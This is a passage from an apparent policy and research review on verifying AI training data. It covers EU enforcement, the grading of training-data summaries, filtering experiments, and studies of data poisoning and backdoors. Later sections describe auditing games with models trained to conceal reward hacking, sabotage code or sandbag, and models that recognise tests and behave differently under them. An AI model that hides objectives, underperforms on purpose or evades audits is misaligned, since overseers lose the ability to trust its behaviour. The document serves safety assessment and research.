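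Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Two days later the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. They included developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about protecting their models from theft, giving outside evaluators access and monitoring use after release. Companies that ignore a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

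The requests were for process evidence, even when they concerned model testing. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. A whistleblower might reveal that a log was false, which an auditor reading the log could easily miss.

In October the EU's attention shifted toward behavior. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers, hacked outside organizations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, including whether it covers models that escape from a test environment. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to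 Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These cases concern what the agents did and are separate from the inquiry into training data summaries.

The AI Office may struggle to pursue both. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

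### How the AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries

Most of what developers write under Article 53 is confidential, but the summaries are public. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for these summaries and grades each one for transparency, based on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. It also grades each one for usefulness, based on whether people can find and understand the information well enough to act on it, for example by objecting to the use of their work.

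Blankvoort and colleagues broke the form into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave contact details and whether it named its crawlers. Each check earns 1 point if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. The evaluators multiply the points by a weight from 1 to 25 that reflects how much they think the check matters. Contact details have a weight of 5, and the date the model went on the market has a weight of 1. If these were the only two checks, a developer that gave only its contact details would score 5 out of 6, or 83%, and one that gave only the date would score 17%.

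Each score is the percentage of available points earned, excluding checks that do not apply. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* sets the minimum for an A+ at 95%, a B+ at 80%, a C at 50% and a D at 25%. The Lab acknowledges that the weights are a matter of judgment. One evaluator scored the first five summaries and then reviewed the results with a second evaluator. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence that two people scoring separately would agree.

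By January 2026, a search had found only those first five, and one of them, for Microsoft's Phi-4, was not clearly meant as a summary under the Act. It scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained the model on public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, so developers can complete the form well, at least when they build their models in the open. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

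The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 public summaries by early August, of which its evaluators had graded 38. They believed that another 20 models needed a summary and had none. Most summaries got a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The Lab concluded that most developers were trying to "box-tick" their way out of their obligations.

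It found that most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. New versions appear regularly, so readers could not tell which pages the model had learned from. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Some, including Mistral, did not give the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them.

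Vague wording was common too. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain day. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which does not establish that it used any. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. These disclosures fail at the lowest grade of process evidence, because a reader cannot tell whether a procedure exists.

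The number of listed summaries has grown since enforcement began. By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 graded and 16 awaiting grades. In August MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but the December list also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Some of the growth may come from better searching, because many summaries were hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page. The number of missing summaries has also risen, to 46.

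| Grade in December 2026 | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The four summaries that earned an A or better on both measures came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France.

### Reasons for disclosing less

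Developers have commercial reasons not to disclose their data sources. A list of sources can show competitors which data are worth buying and help copyright holders sue. In its challenge to AB 2013, xAI argued that disclosure would expose its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that the First Amendment bars the state from compelling such speech. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and Orr reports that xAI is appealing.

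The European Commission accepts part of this argument. It says the form balances the interests of rights holders and developers, and it requires less detail for some sources to protect trade secrets. The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope instead of technically detailed, so a developer that writes a few general paragraphs has some basis for thinking this is enough. Open Future had proposed its own design for the form, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures.

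The form also relies heavily on free text. Blankvoort and colleagues found that this made summaries hard to compare, and they would have preferred more structured fields. Some of the C grades may therefore reflect the form's poor design as much as developers' reluctance to disclose. The form is a better excuse for leaving out the Common Crawl version, which a developer could regard as a technical detail, than for leaving out the list of domains, which the Commission explicitly requires.

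Some of the models that the Lab lists as missing a summary may still comply with the law, and the Lab calls its analysis preliminary. It noted in August that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Sol might not need one if it were a modest modification of Luna. The European Commission also allows several models to share a summary if its content would be identical for all of them. This rule doesn't help Google much, because the Lab objects that Google covered models with significant differences in a single document.

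Developers have made few public replies to the Lab's criticisms. In January, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were trying to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. All three have since published summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues wrote to the four developers whose documents were clearly intended as summaries, but only the Swiss AI Initiative had answered by the time the paper was finished. It confirmed the problems and promised to address them in its next summary. The AI Office's clearest response has been its August requests to companies that had published no form.

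### Disclosure grades and the safety of the data

A high grade means that a developer has told the public a good deal about its data in a usable form, not that the data are safe or even that the summary is true. The AI Accountability Lab assumes that a summary is correct unless it contradicts itself. Of the 242 checks, 46 concern scraped data and apply only to developers that scraped some. A developer that falsely denied scraping could avoid most of them and keep a good grade until somebody exposed it. Honest developers with simple data also benefit. Bria AI, for example, had relatively little to disclose because it trained its image model only on licensed material.

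Larkfield could fill in every field truthfully, receive an A+, and still have enough poisoned documents in its corpus to plant a backdoor. A competitor with cleaner data could receive a D because its lawyers were more cautious about disclosure. The grades might still predict failure if developers who disclose more tend to be more careful, but Blankvoort and colleagues did not design their method to test that.

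Disclosure can still make the data safer indirectly, by letting other people inspect them. If a developer names the version of Common Crawl that it used, outsiders can search the same pages for poison, private records or abuse images. When someone finds a fault in a public dataset, disclosure also lets them identify the models trained on it. But detailed disclosure can help attackers too, by showing them which small websites to plant poisoned text on. The developer could reduce that risk by publishing the list of sites only after it has finished collecting, though this would help less if it planned to crawl the same sites again for its next model.

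## Experiments on the data: filtering and small doses of poison

A filtering record describes what a developer did to its data, but how well it predicts what the model can do is an empirical question. Researchers can test this by training models that differ only in their data, for example with and without a filter, and comparing how they behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experiments on pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback, and researchers mostly run them on models much smaller than commercial ones.

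### How a filter works

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* targets dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could help someone develop either a vaccine or a weapon. Its first stage, a blocklist, searches every document for listed terms, which takes little compute. The filter kept about 92% of the pretraining documents without further review because they contained too few of these terms. The blocklist catches most relevant documents, but it also flags harmless ones because it includes words such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". On the test set that included ordinary web documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

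The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. It reads each flagged document in chunks and scores each chunk from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain the unwanted material. The program removes the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, so a flagged document stays only if every chunk looks almost certainly harmless.

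The choice of threshold matters a great deal. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, but adding a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 reduced this to 0.94%. The classifier kept about 31 million documents that the blocklist alone would have removed. Some were harmless and rightly kept, while others were relevant documents that it missed.

The last step is a human check. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what the filter was supposed to remove. This kind of check can reveal false alarms but not misses, because it covers only flagged documents.

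### Models that never read the dangerous papers

*Deep Ignorance* trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The final stage of training, which covered 50 billion of those tokens, used more scientific and instructional text. One model learned from unfiltered data, and the others learned from data screened by different versions of the filter.

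The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP-Bio, but they had to repair it first because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, where random guessing would score 25%. Three other models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question, so the researchers removed those. They also built a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer.

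| Filter | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, and their general ability hardly changed. On the multiple-choice version, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The three filters are hard to distinguish by their results, even though the blocklist alone removed nearly twice as many final-stage documents as the blocklist with the classifier. An assessor could not have ranked the filters from the number of removed documents alone. Filtering added less than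 1% to the computation needed for training.

Filtering also made the models harder to tamper with. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers related to the threat. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a later training step meant to scramble a model's processing of harmful material. The researchers concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to find it harder to collect good training text.

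The protection does not extend to information in the prompt. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They gave the models the relevant abstract with each question, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied abstract. A low closed-book score therefore does not show that a model would be unhelpful in a product that can search the web. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, in which case the model would add little.

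They also added false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting it to reduce the models' knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the tests. Someone who read only a log of this procedure would have had reason to think the model was safer, because the failure showed up only in the tests.

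### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, one on unfiltered data and one on data filtered to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the filtering threshold they chose, accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

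Filtering had a real but modest effect. The unfiltered model knew little, and two thirds of its advantage remained after filtering. *Deep Ignorance* achieved a larger reduction, but it deliberately removed too much and used different questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about which filter was better.

The most useful result for an assessor is that adding the classifier with the best test score made filtering ineffective. The team had no labeled documents, so it tested its classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by language models. A large model with written instructions about what to flag did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried using it to recheck documents that the small one had flagged. With this second check, filtering slightly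 increased harmful knowledge instead of reducing it. An auditor who saw only the F1 scores would have recommended adding the large model. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the artificial ones in the test.

### Larger models and missed documents

Several studies from 2026 support the main finding on other subjects and at other model sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed about 30 times as much computation as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. When the filter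 removed only medical words and phrases and left the rest of each document, the model needed more than 7,000 times as much. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the range to models with 5 billion weights and tested filtering of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models again widened with model size on the removed subjects and stayed small on other subjects. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes and have not checked whether the trend continues in the largest commercial models.

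The results differ much more on how quickly fine-tuning can restore the missing knowledge. In *DETER*, a filtered model with about a billion weights caught up with the unfiltered one on medical text after only 100,000 tokens. Models with 254 million weights in Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Data Filtering*, needed 85 to 92 million tokens to catch up on biology, and the *Deep Ignorance* models still resisted fine-tuning after 300 million. Part of the difference may arise because *DETER* and Shilov and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text on the subject, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether it could answer questions. A model may pick up the style of medical papers long before it learns the facts. But that cannot explain the gap between the first two studies, so an assessor who needs to know how well a particular model resists fine-tuning will have to test that model.

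Filtering is also sensitive to missed documents. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. When even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter, the model's Spanish improved quickly. The researchers therefore tried confining the unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that they could delete. Stories labeled as Spanish could change only a small, designated set of weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. Unlabeled Spanish stories mostly changed the same weights, because these were already specializing in Spanish. Whenever some stories had escaped the label, this method kept out more Spanish than filtering. In a second experiment, on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

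The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which used 20 common words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to decide which training signals to confine. Even after some retraining on virology, the model remained much more impaired on texts related to biological threats than on ordinary web text, so the effect extended well beyond the 20 words.

Roland and colleagues gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. When every document had a correct label, this worked about as well as filtering. When they removed the labels from half the data, the filtered models predicted text on the sensitive subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. The models with removable modules did only as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 60%, so they had learned less about those subjects, but still a lot.

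With modules, a developer can serve several versions of a model from one training run, for example one with virology knowledge for approved laboratories and one without it for everyone else. Roland and colleagues found that switching a module back on restores the knowledge to its original level, so an assessor also has to confirm that the module is missing from the version the public can use or download.

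### The 250-document result

Filtering experiments test the effect of removing a whole subject from the training data, while poisoning experiments test how little bad data is enough to do harm. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The amount of clean data grew with the model, to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it at random and trained each combination three times. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase.

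Poisoning with 100 documents did not work, but 250 were enough at every model size. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest, in which the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

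A behavior such as subtly sabotaging computer code is harder to teach than gibberish and might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

Still, it is a serious problem for any standard that limits poison to a percentage of the data. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Under a 0.001% limit, the 12 billion tokens used to train the model with 600 million weights could include about 71 of them, fewer than the 100 that failed. The training data for the 13-billion-weight model could include about 1,550, six times as many as it took to plant the backdoor. A percentage strict enough for the small model would therefore be useless for the large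 one. Limiting the number of poisoned documents would make more sense, although an inspector would still have to find them.

### Harmless-looking data

Applying a limit on the number of bad documents requires recognizing them, which nobody can do by reading in the case of subliminal learning. There, a teacher model with some trait writes training examples unrelated to it, and a student model trained on those examples picks up the trait anyway. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a preference for owls passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers. That work found that the student must start from the same weights as the teacher, so only a closely related model can pick up the signal in the examples.

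Narrow training can also have broad effects when the examples come from people. Clarke and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated names of American birds. The model then answered questions about other things as if it were someone from the 19th century. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behavior and then misbehaves on unrelated questions. For example, fine-tuning on risky financial advice made a model give misaligned answers to every kind of prompt the researchers tried. A filter that searched this data for threats, deception or violence could pass every example, because the text doesn't contain the misbehavior that later appears.

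Clarke and colleagues also cite research from 2026 in which data that had passed a content filter still changed the model trained on it.

### Poison that needs clean data

Clarke and colleagues also found that adding clean data can make poison stronger. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student that learned from 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction about German, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

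In another version, the team kept the total at 30,000 examples and changed only the share that was poisoned. With no poison, the student never answered Michael in German. The rate of German answers to Michael peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all of them were.

The proposed explanation is that the student cannot tell from the poisoned examples alone what the trait goes with. Every one of them contains both a number task and the name Michael. The task is the more prominent feature, so the student links the trait to number tasks, and nothing shows up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger:

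L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean data that matches the poison in everything except the trigger and the trait. The constants a and c represent how strongly the student resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 matching clean ones are added. The measured rates were 0% and 72%. One of the two student models learned German from 50,000 poisoned examples alone, which the formula does not explain.

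The same pattern appeared with harmful behavior. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of small tasks under an instruction that explicitly asked it to. After training on these examples alone, the student gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%.

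In these experiments, lowering the share of poison increased the harm over part of the range, contrary to the assumption behind a maximum contamination standard. A developer that diluted a suspicious batch with clean data of the same kind could therefore make it more harmful. But the harm peaked at 20% to 30% poison, which is more than any sensible standard would allow. Small doses are a more practical problem, because about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones were enough for the student to start learning the trait, and that mixture would pass a 1% limit.

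Testing a batch separately would not solve the problem either. An inspector who fine-tuned a small model on the 5,000 poisoned lists would see no German and might approve them. Their effect would depend on what the developer later mixed them with, so the inspector would need to test the final mixture.

These findings come from fine-tuning two small language models, plus a simple image classifier, on data built for the purpose. Nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining, and it depends on the kind of clean data. When the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. This may be why Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, since most of a web corpus does not resemble the poison.

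### What a filtering record predicts

A filtering record is most informative about what a model doesn't know. If Larkfield's filter targeted a broad subject such as virology and caught nearly all the relevant documents, the experiments give good reason to expect that the model will know much less virology. Larkfield could strengthen the prediction by training two small models, one with the filter and one without, since the effect of filtering has so far grown with model size. The unfiltered model is an important baseline. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a test of Evo 2, a biological model whose training data left out certain viral genomes. Fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could tell how much difference the filter had made before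 fine-tuning.

Published records rarely contain enough detail to support such a prediction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that automated filters removed duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and that future filtering will add detection tailored to individual harms. Its account of the filtering gives no catch rate or threshold. A reader can reasonably expect the model to have memorized less personal data than it otherwise would, but has no basis for predicting what it learned about pathogens. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) similarly criticized the leading developers, none of which had given precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed or how they judged success.

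The record is a weaker guide to how a model tends to behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior, even with safety training. It suggests that a model needs precise facts, found in few documents, to explain a laboratory method, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or compliant. If this is right, developers can filter out a subject but have to train and test for good behavior.

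A log of subject filtering is almost no help in detecting planted faults. A filter for virology would not normally remove 250 documents of gibberish or a list of numbers. Records of where the data came from are more useful. Subliminal learning depends on a shared starting model, so Larkfield could use a record of which model wrote each synthetic dataset to spot a risk that no reader would notice in the text. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing source-identifying templates and tags before mixing datasets, because these could act as triggers, but have not tested whether this works.

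## Experiments with planted faults: how often do tests of the model find them?

An assessor can learn little about planted faults from a filtering record, so they have to test the model. Planted-fault experiments measure how often such tests find the fault. One team trains a fault into a model, and a second team looks for it without knowing what it is. If the first team also hands over some models without planted faults, the experiment measures the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

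Researchers call this an auditing game. The "audit" is an investigation of the model itself, so most of the evidence is behavioral. The games are directly relevant to training data because the first team usually plants the fault by training the model on examples or documents written for that purpose. A supplier who tampered with Larkfield's fine-tuning data could plant a fault in the same way.

### Levels of access

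The faults testers can find depend partly on how much access the developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access, three of which matter most here.

| Access | What the assessor gets | What the assessor could do at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers |
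| White-box | The model's weights and internal activations | Study how the model processes a prompt, or fine-tune it |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Search the fine-tuning examples, or check the filtering log |

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. Outside-the-box access includes the training records, so assessors can use it to inspect the data and check process evidence. A developer can grant it with or without white-box access.

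### A hidden objective and the data that taught it

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams investigated the model, and three of them found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). This result shows that skilled people can find such a fault, but because all four teams examined the same model, it is little evidence of how often tests would find other faults.

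People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced them with AI agents, which could play it many times. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which translate activations into terms a person can read. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both rates may be higher than they would be on a new game, because Anthropic had also developed the agents on this one.

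Winning depended mainly on searching the training data and using interpretability tools. The data may have helped because the documents that taught the model an objective may still describe it, even if an attacker has trained the model not to admit to it. A search by meaning can find those documents without the exact wording. Larkfield could offer such a search only if it had kept its fine-tuning data. The assessor would also need some assurance that the archive was complete, since an insider who planted the examples might have deleted them afterward.

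### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to compare testing tools on more than one fault. The models covered 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, using either example conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it. Because direct questions often revealed the behavior, they then trained the models not to disclose it, using a milder method for half the models and a stronger one for the rest.

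The testers were again AI agents. Each agent investigated one model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Every agent could hold ordinary conversations with the model, and most had one additional tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Additional tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text outside any conversation | Black-box | 58.0% |
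| The model writes the user's side of a conversation | Black-box | 53.2% |
| The tester supplies the first words of the model's answer | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the agents used them badly or not at all. Some tools did harm by misleading the agents. For example, models adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they did not have.

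How the researchers trained the fault into the model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the fault from documents and had milder training not to confess it. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training not to confess, and on those models no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. An assessor who quoted 58% as a method's detection rate would be assuming that an unknown fault had entered the model in a way that made it easier to find.

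Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark gives no false alarm rate. An assessor cannot work out a likelihood ratio without one. None of the tools let an agent search the training data, so the results cannot confirm or contradict Anthropic's finding about data access in the earlier game.

### Saboteurs, sandbaggers and sound models

Two other games included sound models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested a light version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. The team fine-tuned three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher then had two hours to examine the results for these three models and two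 sound ones.

The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that catches 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, the false alarm rate could be as high as 78%, because only two sound models were tested.

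The automated part of the audit did much worse on its own, exposing only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report and average scores. Petri's notes on single conversations almost always identified sabotage correctly, but the program lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of conversations, many of which contained other erratic behavior. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that the sound models in the game were more erratic than Anthropic's commercial ones, and that the automated audit would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with a commercial model. Even so, an assessor who receives only a developer's average test scores could miss a fault that is plain in the transcripts.

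Testers did much worse in the other game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, studied sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. Sandbagging could conceal a harmful capability learned from the training data. The testers received two sandbagging models and three sound ones, some of which had odd habits meant to mislead them. After up to 160 hours of work, they had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three sound models.

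That is a catch rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, meaning that a flag in this game made it less likely that a model was sandbagging. Five models are too few to estimate either rate, but the result shows why detecting many "faults" doesn't prove that a test works.

In a second phase, the testers could also fine-tune the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved sound models too, so it was a poor way to tell them apart. Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning to remove possible sandbagging. This is sensible for measuring harmful capability, because an assessor who fine-tunes Larkfield's model before testing it does not have to decide whether it was sandbagging.

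### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, weakens behavioral evidence because the model's behavior in the test may not match its behavior in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

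A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When testers asked afterward, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned the test unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

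*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in a model's activations that it believed it was being tested in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

Evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This difference may arise because the episodes that looked most like tests had the most obvious hazards. In one episode, a model wrote that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, then carried out the task anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments that manipulated models' reasoning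 about tests. In one, the manipulation had little effect on open-weight models, while in another, awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark.

The same review describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer on benchmarks, without mentioning any test. Training data can therefore weaken the behavioral evidence about a model. An assessor could search Larkfield's data for such documents before deciding how far to trust its test scores.

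Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of some behavior in test-like settings and P_D is its rate in settings like real use. Suppose that a model schemes in 5% of tests, and that a developer wants to claim a rate below 10% in use. If other evidence suggests that recognizing a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, ED is −20 points and the rate in use is 25%. The test result would appear to support a claim that is false. Averaging over more settings does not solve the problem. A model that always misbehaves in real use and never in tests has the same average, over an equal mix of the two, as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

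### Remedies for evaluation awareness

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic added realism measures to Petri in January 2026, and in March it studied the effect of giving the automated tester resources from real deployments. Outside testers would need the developer to supply these resources, and newer models may notice smaller differences between tests and real use.

Another approach is to adjust a model's activations so that it behaves as if nobody were testing it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which this worked on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. The method requires white-box access, and it may not work when the difference in behavior arises without being planted.

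Testers might instead try to detect from the activations when a model recognizes a test, and discount those results. Donnelly and colleagues tried this in a planted-fault experiment. They trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. In one setup, the sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from a general-knowledge benchmark but only 5.0% of prompts from a benchmark of harmful requests. The researchers then tried to identify the prompts the model took for tests, using three kinds of interpretability tool that did not rely on the sign. None consistently did better than chance, even though the model was relying on fairly conspicuous cues.

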